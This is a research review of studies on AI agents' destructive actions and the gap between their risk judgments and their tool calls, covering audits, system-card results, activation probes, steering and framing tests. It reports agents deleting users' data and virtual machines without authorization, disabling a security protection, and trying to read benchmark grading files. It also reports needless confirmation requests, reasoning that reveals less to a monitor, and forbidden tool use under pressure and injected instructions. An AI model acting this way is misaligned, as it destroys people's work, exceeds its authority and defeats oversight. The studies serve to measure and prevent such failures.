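In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous commands in the logs of agents that repair and set up computer systems. The agents had full administrator rights and worked on 12 tasks, such as recovering a damaged database. The researchers tested 18 combinations of an agent program and a model, and had a language model review actions from 515 runs.

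The audit flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16%), spread over 16 runs (3.1%). Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the benchmark's own grading files, three destroyed files, and two switched off a security protection. An agent used one of the destructive commands to delete a database's live data and another to wipe a machine so that it would rejoin its group after a network fault.

The rate is low partly because it is counted per command, and an agent issues dozens of harmless commands for each one that matters. The audit also can't show that the other commands were safe. The researchers kept only the positive findings, so an unflagged command may never have been reviewed. Few logs were available for some models, including only 1 of 36 runs for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

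The audit missed most instances of one kind of damage. SQLite can keep recent changes in a separate file, called a write-ahead log, before merging them into the database. Opening a damaged database before copying that file can discard the changes the agent is supposed to recover. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one run made this mistake, yet the audit flagged only three destructive file operations in total. Opening a database to look at it seems like a read-only step, so an agent that makes this mistake has probably failed to predict what the command will do, rather than ignored a risk it recognised.

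### OpenAI's training and tests for coding agents

AI companies can train models to avoid particular kinds of damage. OpenAI has described its efforts in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. A model may revert these edits because they conflict with its own work, which destroys the user's work.

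To discourage this, OpenAI trained the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits while it worked, and rewarded it for leaving them in place. It also built a test of whether models preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to Codex so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. According to the blogger thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the share of tests in which models avoided destructive actions rose from 66% to 76%, and then to 88% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

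The training worked for the situation it covered. But the test closely resembles the training, and a model could pass it by following a simple rule, such as never touching changes it didn't make, so the score doesn't show whether the model can tell which changes it could restore.

The trend did not continue with the next family of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these scores for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models:

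| Model | Avoided overwriting the user's data | Avoided it and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

When testing earlier models, OpenAI added cautionary instructions to the prompt. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without these instructions, which may explain some of the drop. If so, some of the earlier models' caution came from the prompt.

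GPT-5.5 failed to complete the task correctly in half of the cases where it avoided overwriting data (last column). In some of these it may have got stuck before it could do any harm, so its high avoidance score may include some accidental safety.

OpenAI also simulated how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in its employees' coding work. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, including by taking actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one case, a user had authorized it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone.

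OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish and to an assumption that anything not explicitly prohibited is allowed. The virtual machine case was an error about authorization. In the same month, Sol deleted users' home folders because it mistook the target. A test about preserving edits covers neither problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also less likely to lose data or make unauthorized transactions in tests of web browsing and office work.

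This comparison covers many kinds of misbehaviour besides destroying data, so its results can't be added to the earlier series of scores. Astra's count was half of Sol's, but Sol had done worse than GPT-5.5, so this doesn't establish that Astra is better than GPT-5.5.

The flags may also understate Astra's misbehaviour. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the newer simulation used a similar monitor, some of the reduction in flags could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

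### Whether the gap has narrowed

Agents have become safer on some measures. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were 13 and 22 points better at stopping than their predecessors. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. So progress depends on how a developer trains its models and does not follow automatically from greater ability.

The gap between what models judge to be risky and what they do persists, but there is no good evidence on whether it is smaller than in 2025. *Says Block, Still Acts* shows that some models in 2026 still preferred tool calls that they would have blocked when asked. Safer conduct alone doesn't show that the gap has narrowed. A fair test would give older and newer models the same cases, both as questions and as tasks, and include safe cases in each. Tang and colleagues collected judgments and observed actions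 but had no safe cases, while AgentAbstain has them but doesn't collect separate judgments.

### Whether asking first reflects understanding

An agent that asks before deleting a file may have worked out that nobody could restore it. It may also have learned to ask before any deletion, or be following an instruction to ask.

Instructions clearly explain much of agents' caution. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, supplied in the prompt, that sets out when to ask the user. In the company's computer-use tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions and 0.99 on confirming important messages. Yet the same model deleted virtual machines that nobody had specified. It reliably asks when the policy tells it to, but not before every action with serious consequences.

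Models also ask for confirmation when there is no need. An agent that understood the consequences of its actions would have little reason to do this. OpenAI counts unnecessary requests for confirmation as a deceptive behaviour in its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The GPT-5.6 card describes a test for agents that avoid work by asking permission when the task is already clear.

A fixed habit can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always asked would fail the AgentAbstain tasks in which it should act, and the average model completed 81% of those. Models must also be responding to something in the situation. They did best when a necessary tool was missing (67% paired accuracy) and worst when sources contradicted each other (28%). A model can notice that a tool is missing without considering what would happen if it went ahead. Together with the lack of extra caution on state-changing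 tasks, this suggests that models ask mainly because they have met an obstacle or a rule, and less often because they have weighed the consequences.

A more direct test would vary only whether the action is reversible. An agent could receive the same request to delete a file in two versions of a task, one with a verified backup and one without, and with no rule about when to ask for confirmation. If it asked equally often in both versions, it would be following a habit. If it looked for a backup and asked only when there was none, whether it asked would depend on whether anyone could recover the file.

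## What can be read from a model's activations, and what controls the action

Agents often take actions that they would call risky if asked, but behavioural tests can't show why. The network may not represent the risk when it selects a tool call, or it may represent the risk without this affecting the selection. Probes and causal interventions can help distinguish these cases.

### Predicting the risk of the next call

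Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained linear probes to predict, before a model wrote an agent's next tool call, whether the call would be low, medium or high risk. They used two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and a public dataset of recorded agent runs. At each step that called for a tool, they averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens of the context and passed the result through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The probes took these features as input, which are usually easier to interpret than raw activations.

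| True risk | GPT-OSS: calls | Probe correct | Gemma: calls | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 876 | 818 (93%) | 870 | 807 (93%) |
| Medium | 42 | 24 (57%) | 45 | 21 (47%) |
| High | 69 | 49 (71%) | 89 | 61 (69%) |
| All | 987 | 891 (90.3%) | 1,004 | 889 (88.5%) |

Overall, the probes were less than two percentage points more accurate than always answering "low", which would be right on 88.8% of the GPT-OSS calls and 86.7% of the Gemma calls. But always answering "low" would miss every high-risk call, while the probes found about 70% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2% to 3%, so the activations do contain some information about the label. The probes did worst on medium-risk calls, and only about a third of the calls they labelled "medium" really had that label.

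Probes on the full activations, without the autoencoder, reached 94.0% for GPT-OSS and 96.3% for Gemma. Always answering "low" would score 86.1% on the GPT-OSS version of this test, so the probe's margin over that baseline is clearer. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the autoencoder's features because an auditor can inspect them.

### Consequences or tool names

It's less clear what the probes detect. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels by matching tool names against groups of keywords, which labeled 920 tools low risk, 27 medium and 21 high. The high-risk tools include `sendemail`, `deleteaccount`, `getusertoken` and `shell-exec`. A call to `shell-exec` therefore counts as high risk whether it lists files or deletes them. Fetching a login token also counts as high risk, although it destroys nothing.

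A probe could get a perfect score on such labels by predicting the name of the next tool. This is often easy. For example, if a user has just asked an agent to send an email, the agent will probably call `sendemail`. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that the activations encode what the call will change.

Tatsat and Shater think the probe detects cues about consequences, because its most influential features concern passwords, accounts and logging in. But the high group contains `modifypassword`, `forgotpassword` and `registeruser`, so a probe that only predicted these tools would use the same features.

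The probes transferred poorly to a second benchmark with different tools. There they agreed with the risk label on 46.6% of calls for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma, and probes on the full activations reached only 52% to 53%. In one session where an agent traded shares, the GPT-OSS probe rated placing an order as high risk, matching the label, but gave the same rating to looking up the order's details and reading the account information. It may have responded to the subject of trading, or to the order already in the context, rather than to whether the call changed anything. Some of the disagreement may also come from the labels, because the researchers had to map the new tools onto their three risk levels with hand-made rules.

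In a further experiment, Tatsat and Shater set influential features to zero and reran the probe, but not the model. The result therefore shows which features the probe relies on, but Tatsat and Shater leave open whether those features control the tool call. Their test also covered a different probe, for whether the model needs a tool.

Probes can also lose their advantage over simpler measures when conditions change. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari (2026) trained probes on ordinary tool use by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to detect incorrect calls. In runs that included an attempt to override the system's instructions, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty ranked the errors better than the probe did.

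### Identical calls with different tool descriptions

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, controlled the wording much more tightly. They collected 180 pairs of recorded runs. Within each pair, every message and the final tool call were byte-for-byte identical, and only the description of the called tool differed. In one pair, the agent sends a username and a password to a login tool. The safe version of the description names the parameters `username` and `password` and describes them, while the unsafe version names them `u` and `p` and describes neither, so it doesn't indicate which one takes the password.

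The researchers first tested guard models, which other developers had trained to label content or agent runs as safe or unsafe. Given pairs of one safe and one unsafe run, the guards' scores identified the unsafe run no more often than chance. The researchers then computed the average difference between the activations for unsafe and safe runs, and ranked the runs in new pairs by their position along that direction. This ordered up to 94% of pairs correctly using the guards' activations, and up to 98% using those of general-purpose models. The guards' activations therefore contained information that distinguished unsafe runs from safe ones, but this information had little effect on their scores.

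A probe might achieve this by detecting that some description in the prompt was incomplete. To check, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked the edited run above the original in only 54% of pairs, compared with 98% when they edited the tool it did call. The activations therefore reflect a relation between the call and its tool's description, not just the presence of a suspicious word. However, this relation isn't about reversibility, and they didn't rerun the agents to see whether the edits caused harm.

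These models also seem to represent different kinds of harm along different directions. Jiao and Anderson estimated a second direction from pairs of runs with and without openly harmful content, such as advice on turning a drone into a weapon. It was nearly perpendicular to the direction for unsafe tool use, and each direction ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own. A probe trained on dangerous requests may therefore miss a dangerous tool call. Jiao and Anderson classify "destructive or irreversible" operations under unsafe tool use, but they didn't test whether these operations have their own direction.

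They also built a detector, TACIT, by training probes on six benchmarks of agent runs. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights both classes equally. The detector averaged 80.7 with a plain probe on Qwen3-4B, against 62.3 for the best guard. When they trained it on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, its average fell to 62.6, against 61.1 for the guard. In the same test, a plain probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.3, below the guard. More elaborate versions of the detector still beat the guard by up to five points. Part of the drop may come from the benchmarks' different definitions of "unsafe", but much of what the probe had learned evidently applied only to benchmarks like those it was trained on.

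TACIT is also limited as evidence about agents because the model it probes reads a finished record, often of a different agent's work. The model's activations show what can be inferred from the record afterwards, which may differ from what the agent encoded when it chose the call.

### Detecting harm one step ahead

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, probed the acting model itself. They ran agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 194 command-line tasks, 98 of them malicious, such as stealing data or gaining administrator rights. Before each step, they read the activations at the last token of the context and used a linear probe to predict whether the step would be harmful. On tasks not in the probes' training data, the probes were right on 99.2%, 97.5% and 95.4% of steps, respectively.

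All the harmful steps came from malicious tasks, while the harmless ones came from benign tasks or were refusals. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the request was malicious and the model didn't refuse. The researchers added harmless steps that resemble attacks, which makes it harder to succeed by recognizing command names. But the test has no cases where a well-meant request leads to a destructive command, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' home folders.

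Luo and colleagues then tested whether the probe could detect harmful steps one step early by applying it to the step just before each one. It flagged 12 of 13 such steps for Llama and 30 of 31 for Qwen. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, it flagged an average of 97% and 90%. Gemma tended to attempt the whole attack at once, so it had no suitable steps to test.

These figures measure only recall, because the early-warning test has no harmless cases from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. The test of current steps doesn't provide the missing rate, because it left out the preparatory steps of malicious tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers used to judge the transcripts, flagged only 1 of the 13 Llama steps. Without false-alarm rates, we can't tell whether Gemini flagged too few steps or the probe flagged too many. Luo and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

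They also changed the activations of one layer by adding the same amount to each of the ten dimensions that mattered most to the probe. Another language model tried different amounts and kept the output it judged safest and most useful. The table shows how often the agent still took a harmful action.

| Change to the activations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 91.3% |
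| Ten dimensions chosen with the probe | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| Ten random dimensions | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Random direction | 40.0% | 30.4% |

Changing ten random dimensions achieved 83% of the reduction for Llama and 75% for Qwen. Most of the benefit therefore came from disturbing the network and letting a judge choose among the outputs, although choosing the dimensions with the probe helped somewhat. With steering, an average of 18.5% of responses across the three models got stuck in repetition or broke off, compared with 2.2% without it.

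Pushing the other way turned refusals into harmful actions in all 16 Llama cases and 63% of 27 Gemma cases. This is good evidence that the dimensions influence whether a model goes along with an attack, but it reveals little about whether they carry information on what the attack would destroy.

This study also suggests that a direction can be a poor detector in a new setting and still change what the agent does. When Luo and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a tool's output, the probe did not reliably detect the danger. But steering with the same dimensions at that step, which the researchers triggered themselves, cut the share of successful attacks from 86.7% to 6.7%.

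### The same scenario as a question and as a choice

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen and colleagues looked for the opposite case, in which information is easy to read from a model's activations but has little effect on its action. The paper is the most direct test so far of whether a model's safety judgment controls which tool call it makes.

Each scenario contains a task, a set of facts, a policy and several possible tool calls. The scenarios cover code repositories, data and access rights, and fall into 12 families, such as missing consent or an unapproved change. In the main condition, the software can carry out the target call but the policy forbids it. The model receives two matched prompts. In one it must answer ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it must choose the next action. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B on 60 scenarios from three families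 held out of training. Qwen correctly answered BLOCK but preferred the forbidden call in 16 of the 60 scenarios, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

At least some of the information probably remains when the task changes from judging to acting. The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from the judgment prompts and applied it unchanged to activations from the action prompts. In a separate set of 120 scenarios without telltale words, AUROC on unfamiliar families was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from each model's best layer, chosen after the fact, but they are still well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

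Transferring a probe can also shift its scores while leaving their ranking intact. In an easier check on Qwen, the probe scored every forbidden action above every permitted one, an AUROC of 1. But at the original threshold, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was only 50%, which is chance level. Adjusting the threshold alone raised it to 97%. A monitor calibrated on a model's answers could therefore fail on the model's actions even though the activations still distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones.

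### Pushing the judgment and watching the action

The next step was to intervene. Chen and colleagues measured the model's judgment with the score

*m<sub>J</sub> = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)*,

and its preference for the forbidden call *a<sub>t</sub>* with

*m<sub>A</sub> = ℓ(a<sub>t</sub>) − log Σ<sub>a</sub> exp ℓ(a)*.

Here *ℓ* is the average log probability per token of a call, and the sum covers the alternative calls. A lower value is safer for both scores.

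For each score, the researchers computed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations moves the score fastest. They averaged the gradients over the training scenarios to get a "judgment direction" that pushes towards BLOCK and an "action direction" that pushes away from the forbidden call. They then scaled both directions to the same length and added each to one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. In the table, positive numbers are shifts towards safety.

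| Model | Judgment direction: shift in judgment | Judgment direction: shift in action | Action direction: shift in action | Size of the two action shifts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.66 | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 6.52 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% |

The judgment direction strongly changed the judgment but had only 1% to 4% of the action direction's effect on the action. For Gemma, this effect was towards the forbidden call rather than away from it. At other strengths, the judgment direction had less than 11% of the action direction's effect on the action.

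If the forbidden call is 20 tokens long and the whole shift comes from a fall in that call's score, the action direction in Qwen would lower the call's total log probability by 20 × 0.0951 = 1.9. That would cut its probability by about 85%, compared with about 4% for the judgment direction.

The comparison favours the action direction, because the researchers derived it from the same score they then measured. A low percentage therefore doesn't prove that the judgment has no influence. Comparing the judgment direction with a random one helps to show whether it has any, and Chen and colleagues did this in a second experiment.

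In that experiment, a single text contained a line stating that the model's safety judgment was BLOCK and, later, a line asking for its final action. The researchers pushed the activations just before the word BLOCK and kept the word itself the same in every condition. The push again moved the judgment score strongly in all three models, but it changed the later action by only −0.0001 to 0.0013, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a random push of equal size. Pushing along the action direction later in the text shifted the action by 0.04 to 0.21.

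Artificial pushes might put the network in states that never occur naturally, so another test used activations from a version of the scenario in which the policy permits the call. Substituting these at the point of judgment, or making the reverse substitution, again barely changed the later action when the written verdict was held constant.

A single average direction might miss some of the control that judgment and action share, so Chen and colleagues compared the 16 most important directions for judgment with the 16 most important for action. The two sets overlapped by about 1% to 3% at the layers where the action direction worked well, compared with 0.3% for random sets. Two sets of the same kind, built from different halves of the scenarios, overlapped by 42% to 55%, so noisy estimates don't explain the low overlap between judgment and action. The action direction kept almost all of its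 effect after they removed everything it had in common with the judgment set.

### The effect of a written verdict

The safety judgment did affect the action when it was given as text. The researchers added a line to the action prompt that stated the judgment as either ALLOW or BLOCK. Compared with ALLOW, BLOCK shifted the preference away from the forbidden call by 0.13 for Qwen, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Mistral. These shifts were larger than those produced by the action direction in the main test.

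In Mistral, 10 of the 120 activation swaps changed the model's verdict, and the researchers then put the new verdict in the action prompt. The action shifted by 0.13 in those cases and hardly at all in the others. This also suggests that the judgment affects the action mainly through the written verdict, and that the internal state that produced the verdict has little further effect.

This changes how to read the experiment on a single text. The word BLOCK was present in every condition, so a changed judgment could not affect the action by changing the word, as it normally would. The experiment showed that the judgment has little hidden influence beyond the word, which is a narrower finding than that the judgment doesn't matter.

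Chen and colleagues conclude that better recognition of danger or better self-critique may not be enough to make agents safe. That is plausible for recognition that stays inside the network, but a critique can help if the agent reads it before acting. Tang and colleagues' agents acted more safely when a verifier gave them written objections to risky calls. The BLOCK message suggests one reason such text can help, though a model may simply be treating the message as an instruction.

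### Limits of the experiment

All three models are open and have 24 to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models in commercial agents. The 60 held-out scenarios come from only three families. The models also chose from a fixed list of calls without first reasoning in writing. A model that writes out its reasoning may state its own judgment before it acts, and that written judgment could then influence the action.

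The researchers edited one position in one layer at a time and measured changes in preference, not how often an agent switched to a different call. Editing the judgment across several layers at once might affect the action more. Editing the action direction did shift the action, which shows that the method can work. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) lacks such a check. It describes an internal state that predicts how firmly a model has settled on its next action (with a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that used only length), but the tested interventions on that state could not reliably control the action. Because no direction is known to work in that model, the interventions themselves could be the reason for the failure.

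This experiment defines *safety* as compliance with the stated policy, so its probes and interventions concern authorization rather than reversibility. The result shows that a model can encode a prohibition that has little effect on its choice. The same might not be true of information about whether an action is permanent.

### Knowing and doing when a tool is needed

Two other studies found a similar split in a less risky decision, whether to use a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defined need by each model's own ability, so a model didn't need a tool for a question it answered correctly in ten out of ten attempts without one. This definition avoids the disputes over labels that affect judgments of risk, since anyone can check an arithmetic answer.

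By this standard, four small models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B used a calculator needlessly on 38% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama 3.2 3B did not use one when it needed to on 39%.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both probes were often correct, but their directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token before the model's answer. In most cases where the model made the wrong choice about calling the tool, the first probe had correctly predicted whether it was needed.

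The researchers call this a gap between knowing and doing, but some of the "knowing" comes from how they trained the probe. Because they trained it on the correct answers, it could learn to use a signal that the model never uses to judge need, such as the length of an arithmetic expression. Cheng and colleagues note that the form of an arithmetic problem reveals its difficulty much more than the form of a factual question does, and their need probe also did worse on factual questions.

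Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, got similar results with six models and a wider range of tasks. Their probes predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, although the models called tools far too often. Asking the models to reason about need before acting only partly helped, and it badly disrupted tool calling in the Llama models.

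Both teams then used their probes to influence the model's tool calls. Cheng and colleagues forced or prevented the call according to the probe, which reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong choices in arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose a sentence to put at the start of the model's reply, such as a statement that the model could solve the task directly. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. As with the BLOCK message, added text could change a decision that the internal signal had not changed, even though a probe could read that signal.

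These studies support the view that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the information it detects controls the model's action. They can't show that the same holds for risk, because an unnecessary calculation does little harm and developers have had more reason to train models to stop before a dangerous call than before a wasteful one.

### Destructive actions in a frontier model

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models, so this kind of evidence about the strongest models depends on their developers. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on overly aggressive actions that covers the internal representations that mediate destructive actions.

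*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the card, reports that the researchers steered the model along directions associated with emotions and character traits. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Without steering, activity along the positive-emotion directions tended to be high before destructive actions, and activity along the other directions tended to be low.

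This is causal evidence from a frontier model about destructive behaviour, which none of the open-model studies provide. But the directions affected how much the model deliberated before acting. Longer deliberation could prevent damage by, for instance, leading the model to check a path or remember a rule, so the result doesn't require an internal estimate of whether the action is reversible.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, describes a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Emptying a file destroys its contents just as deletion does, so the feature may reflect the evasion of a rule more than the loss of data. Its activity alone doesn't show that it influenced the choice.

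### A control test for reversibility

None of these studies separates reversibility from other kinds of harm. Their labels mark groups of tool names, unclear tool descriptions, attacks, breaches of policy or the need for a tool. Comparing deletions with and without a backup would separate the two, in studies of probes as well as of behaviour, if all of these factors were held constant.

Suppose a folder contains `trial_a.csv` and `trial_b.csv`, each with a month of measurements. The user asks the agent to delete one of them and is entitled to do so. A log shows that one file has a verified copy that the agent could restore. This gives four versions:

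| File with a copy | File to delete | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| `trial_a.csv` | `trial_a.csv` | Yes |
| `trial_a.csv` | `trial_b.csv` | No |
| `trial_b.csv` | `trial_a.csv` | No |
| `trial_b.csv` | `trial_b.csv` | Yes |

Each log and each request appears once in a reversible case and once in an irreversible one, so neither predicts reversibility by itself. The tool, the permission and the value of the data never change. A linear probe can predict reversibility only if the network has already combined the log and the request, because adding separate signals for each doesn't give the answer.

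A probe might still detect only that the requested file appears in the log. Half of the logs could instead list the files whose backups failed, which would rule this out by reversing the meaning of an entry. Jiao and Anderson's placebo edit would also help. Here, it would change the backup of a file that nobody has asked the agent to delete.

Experimenters would then need to vary the other properties in the same way, for example by adding a rule that forbids the deletion or by making the files worthless exports. If the probe's score rose with the prohibition or the value of the data while the backup stayed the same, the probe would be measuring general harmfulness. The best evidence for a general representation of reversibility would be a probe trained on file backups that also worked on a different mechanism, such as bookings with or without a free cancellation period.

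To test for a causal effect, the experimenter would push the activations towards "irreversible" just before the agent chooses, and record whether it deletes the file, copies it first or asks the user. For comparison, the experimenter would also try random pushes of equal size and pushes along directions for severity and prohibition. Pushing along a direction derived from the action itself would show whether the intervention can change the choice at all.

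Copying a file before deleting it protects against permanent loss, but it doesn't make a forbidden deletion acceptable. So if a push towards "irreversible" made the agent copy the file more often, without making it more likely to report that the deletion was forbidden, the direction would be specific to reversibility. A push towards "reversible" should likewise not make the agent more likely to carry out a forbidden deletion.

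## Whether the judgment holds under misleading or adversarial framing

Framing tests check whether a model's decision depends on wording by changing the text around an action while keeping the action and its effects the same. For example, a valuable file might be named `results_old.csv`, which makes it look disposable, or a pasted note might claim that a manager has approved its deletion.

### How a framing test works

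The experimenter presents each case twice, once in its original wording and once with a new framing, and counts how often the decision changes. *Framing Matters* (2026) calls this share the flip rate:

*flip rate = #{y<sub>base</sub> ≠ y<sub>frame</sub>} / N*,

where *y<sub>base</sub>* is the decision in the original wording, *y<sub>frame</sub>* is the decision under the new framing and *N* is the number of cases. The decision can be a risk judgment or a tool call.

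Models also change some of their answers when a question is reworded without a change in meaning, so the paper includes a neutral paraphrase as a baseline. If 9% of decisions change under a new framing and 6% change under a paraphrase, the framing adds only three percentage points.

Many studies report the change in how often the agent takes the harmful action, rather than the flip rate. This measure can miss flips because those in opposite directions cancel out. If a new framing switches 10 decisions in 100 from harmful to safe and another 10 from safe to harmful, the harmful-action rate stays the same, although the flip rate is 20%.

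Some changes in wording should affect whether an agent deletes a file, such as an added sentence from the user permitting it. Renaming the deletion tool `tidy_file` should make no difference if its description still makes clear that it deletes files. A claim of permission from an unknown source is harder to handle, because the agent needs some way to check it.

An agent that always deletes or never deletes has a flip rate of zero, so a good test also needs cases in which the permission or the effects really change.

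Framing can shift a judgment even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes the odds in high-stakes decisions as either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of a bad one. Models assigned more risk when given the chance of a bad outcome. This shift was about five times as large when the good outcome had a 20% chance as when it had an 80% chance. Even with a prompt meant to prevent framing effects, models switched between recommending an action, advising against it and making no recommendation in 22.8% of cases. However, the models were only giving advice, not making tool calls.

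### Harmless-sounding names

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether agents would use a forbidden tool. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. Each scenario gives the agent a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other by name and explain the harm it would do.

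The safe tool always returns an error that the agent clearly did not cause. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool, while successive messages increase the pressure to finish. A run counts as a failure if the agent calls the forbidden tool even once.

The researchers then repeated the runs with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool, leaving its function and the warning unchanged. The table shows the share of scenarios in which agents used the tool.

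| Model | No pressure, alarming name | Pressure, alarming name | Pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Mean of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The three models that resisted pressure best, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, were also the most sensitive to the name. Their failure rates rose by 30 to 44 points even though the prompt contained the same warning, so much of their caution evidently depended on the name. The Gemini models changed less, but they were already failing in most scenarios. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

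Renaming a tool can change more than how dangerous it sounds. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, tried to separate these effects by rerunning existing tests in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful. They changed the tool names but kept the harmful action and the scoring the same.

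In one benchmark, Agent Security Bench, many tools had names that suggested an attack. Replacing these with neutral names raised the attacks' success rate by 11.7 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In another benchmark, MCPTox, most names were already neutral, so the researchers replaced them with threatening ones. The success rate fell by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 4.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

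They then tried neutral names that matched the threatening ones in length, capitalization and number of tokens. For GPT-5-mini, these reproduced 8.5 points of the 11.0-point drop, so something about the new names other than threatening words can cause most of it. PropensityBench's two sets of names also differ in more than tone, so its results may overstate how much the models relied on alarming words.

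An alarming name can also make an agent avoid a harmless tool. In a third benchmark, AgentDojo, the researchers added threatening words to the names and descriptions of ordinary tools. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini hardly changed (−0.5 points, 95% interval −3.7 to 2.5), but the agent's score on legitimate tasks that needed those tools fell by 5.4 points.

### Pressure and claimed authority

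The pressure messages in PropensityBench cover six themes, including deadlines, financial losses and threats to replace the agent. Each series has 12 messages, which become more intense and come from supposedly higher-ranking senders as the series progresses. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of urgency and authority.

Some of the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% may also come from the length of the runs with pressure, which could be up to 13 times as long and so gave the models more chances to make a forbidden call, when a single one was enough to fail. But the pressure messages probably had an effect too, since more than 90% of the forbidden calls by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after a pressure message.

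*Lumen-bench* (2026) reports much smaller effects than PropensityBench. With a neutral system prompt, agents took harmful actions in 12.3% of cases without pressure, 14.8% when the pressure came from an authority and 15.1% when the request included a justification. Appeals to what everyone else was doing lowered the rate to 10.7%. One likely reason is that the safe tool never works in PropensityBench, so agents can finish only by breaking the rule.

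Lumen-bench also tests whether agents avoid harm only because they can't use the tools. It pairs 11 harmful requests with legitimate tasks that use the same operations, and 30 models completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks. Counting only the pairs in which a model completed the legitimate task raised the harmful-action rate from 9.5% to 9.9%, so inability explains little of the agents' restraint.

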